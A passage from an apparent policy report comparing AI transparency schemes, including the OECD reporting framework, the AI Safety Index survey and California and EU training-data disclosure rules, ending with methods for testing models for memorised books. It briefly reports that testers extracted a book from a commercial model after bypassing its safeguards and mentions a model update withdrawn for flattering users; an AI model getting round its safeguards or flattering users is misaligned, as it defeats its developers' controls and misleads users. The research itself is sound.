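The study's most serious criticism is that the answers often lacked substance. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were piloting. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and they tended to say they had policies on privacy without explaining what those involved. The researchers blame this partly on the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something, not how. They also found that some of the developers under the most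 public scrutiny, which had the resources to give detailed answers, relied heavily on documents they had already published and stayed vague about how their policies work in practice.

It was also unclear whom the reports were for. About half of the survey's respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness outside those networks is probably lower. Companies choosing an AI supplier could benefit from the reports, but many did not know about them or did not see them as relevant. The study gives no readership figures.

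Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon by the time it was published. These ties do not seem to have kept the study from criticizing large developers.

### The case for the exercise

Supporters argue that the framework can be worthwhile even if few outsiders read the reports. To answer the 39 questions, a company has to bring together its engineers, lawyers and executives, who may discover that nobody is responsible for a particular risk or that two teams follow different policies. Several participants told the OECD that the work had unexpectedly clarified roles and improved communication. A company can then read its competitors' reports to see how they handle the same problem. Smaller firms could learn from Google's account of releasing a product first to its own staff, then to trusted testers, then to a small share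 of users.

This benefit is plausible, and companies can't get it from the Transparency Index when the researchers write their reports for them. But the evidence so far comes from organisations that chose to take part and had reason to speak well of the experience. Bogen and colleagues recommend asking companies how reporting has changed their practices, which would give readers something more concrete to judge.

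Participants were much less keen on letting others rank them. They told the OECD that rankings could punish honesty and discourage companies from reporting. The University of Tokyo team met similar objections when it proposed a scoring system. The worry about honesty is reasonable, since a company that admits to a weakness could rank below one that hides it. But the framework's stated purpose includes making risk measures comparable, and any real comparison will make some companies look worse than others. Bogen and colleagues point out a drawback of the present arrangement, since companies with strong practices have less reason to take part if readers can't distinguish them from the rest.

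### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a new version of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Participants in the first round had asked for more structured answers and for questions suited to their role, and the OECD also wanted to attract smaller companies. According to the OECD (2026), the new version is simpler and is updated for newer technology, including AI agents, which can plan and act with some independence.

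The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces many of the text boxes with lists of options to tick. Respondents first say whether they develop models, build applications or deploy AI, and each question is marked with the roles it is meant for. The form has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, but it adds more than 40 follow-ups, so it may be easier to fill in but not much shorter.

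Some of the changes address weaknesses in the first version. Using incident reports is now one option in a long list of practices, and a separate question covers how the organisation uses them to update its risk assessments and trigger corrective action. Another question covers who has the authority to release a model and what evidence they need. An organisation can no longer answer these questions properly with just "yes", although it could still refer readers to its website.

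Other changes make answers easier to count but not necessarily more informative. Most of the lists have no box for "we don't do this", so a reader can't tell whether an empty box means the organisation lacks the practice or overlooked the option. The list of controls for AI agents is an exception because it includes "Not currently implemented".

The answer options can also make a developer's safeguards look stronger than they are. Under safeguards for the lawful use of training data, a developer can tick "tokenization activities as part of a transformative data preparation process". Tokenization means splitting text into tokens, which practically every developer of language models does. "Transformative" is a term from American copyright law that developers use to defend training on other people's work. A developer can therefore tick this option without doing anything to protect authors.

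Bogen and colleagues had also recommended that organisations state which parts of their reports an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was and what the auditor found. Version 2.0 asks about outside testing of AI systems but not about audits of the report itself. Most questions have a field for the tools and metrics the organisation uses, but the form does not ask for the results.

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 35 reports from the 2026 round. Ten came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. The respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and apparently Google, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had done so. Amazon and Mistral were among those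 that had not.

IBM, which scored highest in the 2025 Transparency Index, has not reported in either round, and neither have Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. To report, organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has signed up to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions.

At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round reported again. Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs had let more than a year pass since their first reports. The *Frequently Asked Questions* treat a gap of that length as grounds for removal from the list of participants, but the announcement of version 2.0 invites organisations to update their reports annually.

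## The company survey in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index gives AI developers letter grades for how well they manage the risks of their systems. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions, most recently in July 2026. The institute wants to grade what companies do as well as what they reveal, so it needs facts that companies have not made public. It asks for some of these facts in a survey and later publishes the answers.

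| Edition | Companies graded | Indicators | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 34 | 3 (OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai) |

Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer.

### From evidence to a letter grade

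The institute's staff start with public evidence, such as company documents, safety test results and news reports. In April 2026 they also emailed the survey to the companies. It has 34 questions, most of them multiple choice. Sixteen of the 34 are about whistleblowing, meaning employees' reports of wrongdoing or danger, and the rest cover outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. Companies may skip any question.

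Staff then sort the evidence by indicator into grading sheets, with the survey answers highlighted, and send the sheets to a panel of outside experts. The Future of Life Institute had seven panellists for the Summer 2026 edition. Each graded companies in the areas they knew best. The six areas are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base a governance grade mainly on whistleblowing while another mostly ignores it. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to zero for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each area and then averages the six area scores.

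| Company | Answered in Winter 2025 / Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Governance, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes / yes | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B |
| OpenAI | yes / yes | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes / yes | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C- |
| Meta | no / yes | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai | yes / yes | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | F |
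| Alibaba Cloud | no / no | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D- |
| xAI | yes / no | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F |
| DeepSeek | no / no | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | not graded / no | not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

OpenAI's 2026 grade is a C+ in the institute's text but a C in its table. The C matches OpenAI's score, which is below the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI therefore fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points.

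### Questions about whistleblowing

The whistleblowing section opens with "Does your company have a WB policy & function covering frontier AI-focused staff?" It also includes a question about whether the public can read the policy without logging in. Later questions cover what employees may report, how the company protects them and who investigates. The table gives some of the published answers.

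| Question | Answer | What an outsider can check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Google DeepMind, Winter 2025: yes, with a link to Google's code of conduct | Whether the link leads to a whistleblowing policy | What Google's internal policies contain |
| Which concerns does it cover? | OpenAI, Summer 2026: four of the five listed, but not misleading communications about AI capabilities | The wording of OpenAI's published policy | Whether the company takes up such reports |
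| Can investigators act without management's approval? | OpenAI, Summer 2026: yes, even in cases involving senior managers | Whether the policy provides for this | Whether they have ever done so |
| How quickly does the company respond? | OpenAI, Summer 2026: it acknowledges a report within 7 days and gives an update within 30 | The deadlines in the policy | Whether it meets them |
| Could contracts deter people from speaking about AI safety? | OpenAI, Summer 2026: confidentiality clauses can limit public statements but not reports to regulators | Contracts that come out through former staff or lawsuits | All the other contracts |

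Google's answer failed the easiest of these checks. Google ticked "Public WB policy" and added that it also had "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing". In its 2026 grading sheet, the institute states that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. Google may have read the question generously rather than tried to mislead, since the code of conduct does include instructions for raising concerns and a ban on retaliation.

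OpenAI's answer about misleading communications is easier to believe because it is unflattering. The company left that box empty in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and anyone can compare the answer with its published policy. Its answer about deadlines changed between the two editions. In Winter 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no specific timelines. After OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, the institute gave it full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days.

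All 16 questions are about the company's whistleblowing policy and the arrangements around it. None covers how many reports the company received, how many it investigated or what happened to the people who made them. Microsoft and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so asking for these figures would not be unusual. Without them, readers cannot tell from a company's answers whether employees use an excellent policy or are too afraid to.

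The panel gets some evidence about practice from a separate indicator, for which Future of Life Institute staff collect news reports and court cases. Meta told the institute that it had a "comprehensive" whistleblower policy, available to employees but not the public. The institute also recorded that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, against its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute is about her memoir, not AI safety, but reviewers reasonably counted it against Meta, since employees deciding whether to speak up will notice how the company treats its critics.

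### Publishing a policy or describing it

In Winter 2025, Anthropic kept its whistleblowing policy private but wrote that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future". By the next edition, it had published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Its broader whistleblowing policy, which covers violations of law and other company rules, remains internal. OpenAI has also published its whistleblowing policy. Google's and Meta's policies are known only from their survey answers and related public documents.

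The institute's staff rate these policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawing on international standards for whistleblowing. In 2026 Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google's unpublished policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's published one. Companies get credit for publishing under a separate indicator, which covers how much of the policy the public can see. But when rating quality, the staff treat a company's description of its policy much like the policy itself.

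For example, the institute asks whether the policy protects employees who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. In Winter 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the most favourable option, "Full – broadly protected under all listed conditions above". OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, which leaves out journalists. In 2026, the institute rated each policy on whether it protects employees who go to the media. Google got 10, OpenAI got 5, and Anthropic, whose policy the institute's staff could now read, got 0.

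Anthropic's earlier answer may still have been true, because its internal policy might contain the protection that its published one lacks. Google got full marks for a clause that nobody outside the company can read. Reviewers can find the gaps in a published policy, but they may give the benefit of the doubt to a company that only answers the survey. OpenAI's 5.4 therefore deserves more trust than Google's 5.6.

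### The emergency drill

Another question asks which parts of an emergency response a company has in place. One of the boxes is for companies that have held a "full live emergency response drill/simulation" within the previous 12 months. The other boxes cover:

- a tested ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular features quickly
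- a written plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- 24-hour contacts with government agencies

According to the Future of Life Institute, three companies answered in Summer 2025, and none ticked the box for the drill. Zhipu AI ticked the other four boxes and xAI ticked the first two in the list above. A year later Z.ai ticked all five. It gave no date, scenario, list of participants or result, so outsiders cannot check whether the drill took place or went well. Government agencies could at least confirm whether Z.ai had given them a contact.

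One reason to believe Z.ai is that it left the drill unticked the year before, so it does not seem to tick every box automatically. But its answers about safety frameworks, documents setting out how a developer will handle severe risks, are less reassuring. In Summer 2025 it said it had published one and was putting it into practice. In 2026 it said it had not published one, and the institute found none. Unless Z.ai had withdrawn a framework in between, the first answer was wrong. The institute nevertheless praised Z.ai in 2026 for "meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

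OpenAI wrote several paragraphs instead of ticking the boxes. It described its response plans and gave one real example, its withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users too much. Outsiders could see the withdrawal, so it is better evidence of a working rollback than a ticked box. OpenAI did not mention a drill in either year. Its 2026 text was almost the same as its Summer 2025 text, but it said the rollback had taken place "last year" instead of "within the last year", so by 2026 the rollback may have fallen outside the 12 months in the question.

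Anthropic referred the Future of Life Institute to three of its own documents. It had done much the same in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), where it wrote "Please see our RSP and transparency hub for more". The 2026 table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta. The survey therefore shows that one of the five companies that returned it claims to have held a drill, but not whether the other four have. The form has a "None of the above" box, but a company cannot answer "no" to the drill alone.

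### Whether answering raised grades

Companies that answered the survey scored much higher than those that did not. They averaged 1.83 points compared with 0.58 in Summer 2026, and 1.87 compared with 1.03 in Winter 2025.

Answering the survey can raise a company's grade, because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed completing the survey among Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's achievements, and advised Meta to complete it. Answers can also earn credit for unpublished policies, as Google's did, because the whistleblowing rating is zero where staff have no information. The effect on the overall score is probably modest, since information sharing makes up a sixth of the total and raising that grade from a D to a C would add about 0.17 points.

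Two companies changed whether they answered the survey between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. Meta answered for the first time in these three editions, and its score rose by 0.22, the only increase among returning companies. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and carried out more safety evaluations, which may explain the increase. xAI stopped answering and its score fell by 0.52, but this is not clear evidence of a penalty for not answering, because DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell by 0.55.

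xAI's silence was also incomplete. For the 2026 whistleblowing rating, the institute reused the answers xAI had given in Winter 2025, including a full 10 for protecting employees who report in good faith. Z.ai, by contrast, returned both surveys but revealed nothing about whistleblowing. It chose "Prefer not to answer" in Winter 2025 and "No changes since last year" in 2026. Its governance grade fell from D to F, and overall it finished 0.01 points above Alibaba, which had not answered at all.

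These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of answering the survey. A company that already has a safety team and written policies has more to report and more reason to reply, and it would probably get a better grade even without replying. The grading also changed, because two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. DeepSeek's governance grade fell from D to F although the institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation there, which suggests that the reviewers had become stricter. To isolate the effect, the institute could ask some reviewers to grade the same companies without seeing the survey answers.

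### Objections and replies

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its choice of indicators reflects this. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. One of the indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed this statement. This seems out of place, because a developer could disclose everything about its practices and still disagree with the institute about a ban. The indicator may have little effect on the grade, since Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company still got a D for information sharing.

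The institute replies that independent experts assign the grades, that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they can give any indicator as much weight as they like. It also points out that its six areas overlap with the EU's code of practice and the G7 process. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the institute dictates the results, but its staff still choose the reviewers, write the questions, assemble the evidence and rate the whistleblowing policies.

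Relying on experts also makes the grades subjective. Reviewers have a written scale, but a B in governance allows for "minor gaps" and a C for "limited clarity", and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about which applies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed. The Transparency Index, whose yes/no scoring requires less judgement, does report how often its scorers agreed.

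Another objection is that checkboxes encourage companies to interpret their own practices generously. Google DeepMind ticked "fully implemented" for its safety framework, while OpenAI ticked "Implementation in progress". The panel gave OpenAI's framework the higher grade, so the answers may reflect differences in how the companies define "fully" more than differences in what they have done. The institute's grading sheet lists Google's framework as in progress and does not explain the discrepancy.

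The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It publishes the answers, so others can challenge them. The 2026 table needs careful reading, however, because an answer beginning "Meta maintains" appears in Anthropic's column in the whistleblowing section, and a comment about Google's Gemini appears under OpenAI elsewhere. Readers can compare the table with the companies' individual responses, which the institute also links to.

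Companies sometimes choose unflattering answers. OpenAI disclosed that outside safety testing of its latest model finished only after many of its teams had started using the model. It also answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify authorities if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. These answers gave reviewers something specific to criticise, which a refusal would not have, and the institute's recommendations to OpenAI address both points.

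### When the commitments behind an answer change

The institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI can now adjust its framework's requirements if competitors behave differently. Reviewers judged that Google had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked.

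Such changes can alter what a survey answer means even if the company would answer the same way again. In Winter 2025, Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy covered violations of its public safety framework. The policy it has since published also covers them, and the institute gave it 10 out of 10 on this point. But Anthropic has updated that policy to match version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has a weaker pause commitment. An employee who complained that the company had failed to pause could have pointed to a broken rule under the old version, but the same complaint might not describe a violation under the new one.

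Other answers can go out of date. In 2025, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it would notify the US government when a model needed a certain level of safeguards, and cited the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force. Anyone who relies on that answer now has to check whether the current version still contains the commitment. The "No changes since last year" option, which Google DeepMind and Z.ai used in 2026, makes this harder because readers must look up the earlier answer and check whether the documents behind it have changed.

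## Training-data disclosure under California and EU law

The schemes described so far depend on developers agreeing to answer, but California and the European Union require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Companies told the Transparency Index less about training data than about any other subject. In the EU, a developer that leaves an answer out can now be fined.

### What California requires

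California's law, usually known by its bill number, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and developers must update their websites before each new release or substantial modification. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 items to post:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
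3. the number of data points, which may be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
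10. when the developer collected the data
11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI

California's law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems offered only to federal bodies. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the current wording, which comes from a routine maintenance bill for the state's codes. The section sets no penalty of its own.

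AB 2013 may also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The law firm expects many developers to base their filings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so a vague answer from either could become standard.

### What the EU requires, and who may see it

The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content for every general-purpose model, including open-source ones. Developers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires more detail about some data sources than others.

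| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public datasets used for that medium, and a general description of the rest |
| Material licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
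| Web pages it crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by volume of content |
| Users' data | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, by name if they are on the market |
| Anything else | A description in prose |

Smaller companies may list fewer domains. All developers also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, and they tick one of three size bands for each medium. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all ticked it, so a reader can't tell which of them trained on the most text.

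The Model Documentation Form is a separate document in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter use the form to meet two other duties in the AI Act, keeping technical records for regulators and informing businesses that build on their models. It covers in more detail how a developer obtained, selected and filtered its data. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and national authorities can see the form on request. Businesses that build on the model get the parts meant for them, including the type and origin of the data and the curation methods. The public has no right to see any of it. xAI has not signed the transparency chapter, but the legal duties behind the form still apply to it.

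Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) explains that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone during the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, gain access to models and order corrections. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a developer that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

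The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer trained on a particular book or article. A developer is therefore much easier to punish for leaving a field empty than for making a false statement about somebody's work.

### Four developers' answers

Four summaries from the summer of 2026 show how developers handled the same fields. They are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and SpacexAI's (formerly xAI's) *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6.

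In the table, a "specific" answer gives a name or date that a reader can use. A "generic" answer would fit almost any developer, and "absent" means the developer left the question unanswered.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-crawled domain names | Generic: kinds of site, such as patent repositories | Generic: kinds of site, and endings such as .com | Generic: sectors such as education and government | Generic, except that it names X, its own platform |
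| Large public datasets | Specific in part: Common Crawl, with no version | Specific in part: Common Crawl, with no version, and unnamed datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace | Generic: no dataset named | Generic: public sources on the internet |
| Private datasets from third parties | Generic: "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Generic: "diverse domains and content types" | Generic: subjects such as mathematics | Generic: licensed images, custom datasets and similar |
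| Dates of crawling | Specific: March 2013 to May 2026 | Specific: March 2024 to July 2026 | Absent: gives the model's knowledge cut-off instead | Specific: January 2024 to June 2026 |

The question about domain names is the most important one for newspapers and forums that want to know whether a developer copied their pages. The Commission gives "example.com" as the format, but none of the four companies supplied the list. Knowing that Anthropic crawled sites ending in .com is too general to help them. Leaving out the version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a smaller but avoidable omission. Each release contains different pages, so outsiders could use the version number to look up what was in it.

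Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model", but "Yes" for interactions with its other products, giving ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra, which had not yet been released, but anyone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that their chats were not used for training. On licensing, OpenAI added a third box, "Other", instead of choosing yes or no. Its crawling dates include March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, but its California filing says data collection began in about 2018.

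Several of xAI's sentences match OpenAI's word for word. Both companies claim "substantial representation across EU official languages", for example, and both use the same two sentences to explain why they generate synthetic data. These descriptions may be true, but readers cannot learn from them how the two models differ. However, xAI also disclosed that it trained Grok 4.6 on anonymised workflow data from Cursor, a coding tool, which is the sort of detail the template was meant to produce.

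The California filings are less detailed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. Its answer on personal information, that "some of our data may include" it, is generic. Anthropic's filing is longer, but some of its answers are also uninformative. Johnston compares it with the law item by item in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* On aggregate consumer information, Anthropic answered that its datasets may include some "to the extent such information is present". For collection dates, it referred readers to its model documentation, but Johnston found no such dates in the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then its latest public model. Johnston also believes, based on a detection tool, that Claude wrote the filing.

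Comparing a company's California and EU filings can reveal more than reading either alone. Anthropic wrote in its California filing that it trained on "billions of tokens", but in its EU filing for Claude Opus 5 it ticked "more than 10 trillion". In the California filing, it listed its data sources as the web, third parties, users and its own staff. The EU template has a catch-all question about other sources, and there Anthropic added that some of the data came from "acquired physical texts".

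### How well developers have complied

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for EU training-content summaries from six prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller organisations and a Microsoft document that resembled the template. They scored these on 242 points, such as whether the developer had named itself and whether its answers were clear. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft had answered a question about data sources by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

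Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports the count in early August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that in the lab's view needed one but had none that it could find. Among Chinese developers, only MiniMax had filed by August, but Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since followed. The threat of fines is the obvious explanation for the increase, although developers also released many new models in those months.

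The quality of disclosures has improved much less than the quantity. For transparency and usefulness respectively, GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Grok 4.5 two Cs. Small and publicly funded projects still take most of the top places. They often have less to hide, because a developer that trains only on open datasets can name them.

The lab could find no training-data summaries for four of IBM's Granite models or two of Writer's, although the two companies scored highest in the 2025 Transparency Index. Both had answered detailed academic questions about their data, so reluctance to disclose seems an unlikely reason. They may disagree about which models the law covers, or the summaries may be somewhere hard to find. The lab came across several other companies' summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about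 the AI Act.

A summary could meet every legal requirement and still lose points, because Blankvoort and colleagues graded the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory. One researcher scored each document and another verified the result, which is a weaker check than independent scoring. The paper's arithmetic is also hard to follow. The eight transparency section scores for Bria, an image model, average 92.5%, but its overall score is 87%. Small differences between grades therefore mean little. The missing domain names are better evidence of poor compliance, because anyone can check the summaries and see that the lists aren't there. The lab said the AI Office was looking into compliance.

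### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. It argued that datasets are valuable because rivals don't know about them, and that the law would hand competitors "a roadmap", in a phrase quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. Forcing a company to give up such secrets without payment would, on this view, be an unconstitutional taking of property. xAI also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech and, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), that it is too vague.

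According to the legal commentator Julius Hattingh, the law's drafters say it helps the public identify risks in AI systems. Its defenders can also point out that it requires a "high-level summary" and accepts ranges and estimates, so a company can describe its sources without disclosing the data or how it combined them.

In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. But xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as trade secrets, and he found its argument too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The ruling is provisional. The judge found only that xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, according to *xAI Loses Bid to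 Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Brittain, 2026). xAI has appealed.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for unusual sources. If a rival learned that one obscure archive had greatly improved Grok's reasoning, it could try to license the same archive. The argument is much weaker for broad categories, since competitors already assume that xAI trains on web pages, code and posts from X. xAI published its EU summary while the California case was pending, so it can evidently describe its data in general terms without serious harm to its business. xAI could reply that it protected its secrets by leaving out the list of domains.

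### What the courts uncovered

Lawsuits have revealed much more about training data than either law. Meta's February 2023 paper on its first LLaMA model named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, among the model's training sources. The novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors used this information to sue Meta that summer. When Meta released Llama 3 the following year, it told the public only that the data came from "publicly available sources".

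Internal documents that emerged in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that Meta's AI team had permission to use LibGen, a large pirate library, after the question had gone up to Mark Zuckerberg. The precautions Meta's staff recorded included not mentioning LibGen in public. Meta's description of its data as "publicly available" may have been literally true, since anyone can download files from a pirate library, but an author reading it would hardly have guessed that the data came from one.

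In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi. It had also bought huge numbers of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. In 2024, as Johnston recounts, it hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world". The judges in both cases ruled that the training itself was lawful on the evidence before them, but Alsup objected to Anthropic's building a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over those copies.

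Johnston argues that Anthropic should have mentioned both the pirated and the scanned books in its California filing. The case for the scanned books is strong, because Anthropic has since acknowledged "physical texts" in the EU. The case for the pirated books is less clear, because a company can download a file and never train on it, and AB 2013 covers only data used to train systems released since 2022. To tell whether the law required Anthropic to disclose them, an outsider would need to know which files went into which model.

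A developer could also complete the EU template properly without naming a collection like Books3. At an average of 130,000 tokens per book, its 200,000 books would come to about 26 billion tokens. If the developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets, the 3% threshold for naming a dataset would be 300 billion tokens. Books3 would fall below that, so it would need only a general description. Neither law requires a developer to state whether it obtained its copies legally.

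### Testing a claim from the model alone

Outsiders without a court order can sometimes test a claim about training data by questioning the model. One method, called extraction, checks whether the model can reproduce a text it should not know by heart. A tester would typically:

1. choose a long passage that other people have rarely quoted, and switch off the model's access to web search
2. give the model the first 50 tokens or so and let it continue
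3. compare the continuation with the original, word for word
4. repeat this across the whole book, and on similar texts written after the model's training ended

A long exact match is strong evidence, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce one by chance. To have an even chance of completing a 50-token passage, it must give each correct token an average probability of about 98.6%. At 90% per token, the chance falls to about one in 200.

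Testers can directly calculate the probability that an open-weight model will reproduce a given passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of commercial systems through their ordinary interfaces. The tests recovered about 77% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3, and nearly 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after its safeguards were bypassed. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

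The low figure for GPT-4.1 does not show that OpenAI left the book out. The model may have memorised less of it, or its safeguards may have worked better. Kadrey's own novel *Sandman Slim* is clearer evidence that authors cannot use this test to rule out copying. Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.13% of it from Llama 3.1 70B, although Meta had copied his books for training. Models memorise texts that appear many times in their data, and a less famous novel may appear only once or twice.

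A successful extraction shows that the model trained on the text but not where the developer got it. The text of Harry Potter, for example, could have come from LibGen, a licensed copy or chapters that fans posted online.

Membership inference estimates whether a text was in the training set from how well the model predicts it, and is meant to work even when the model cannot reproduce the text. The tester measures how much probability the model gives to each successive token, then compares the result with results for similar texts that the developer certainly did not use. If the model predicts the text unusually well, the text may have been in the training set. A fair comparison is hard to find. Books published after training ended are safely outside the training set, but they also differ from earlier books in style and subject, so the test may detect a book's age instead of its presence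 in the data.

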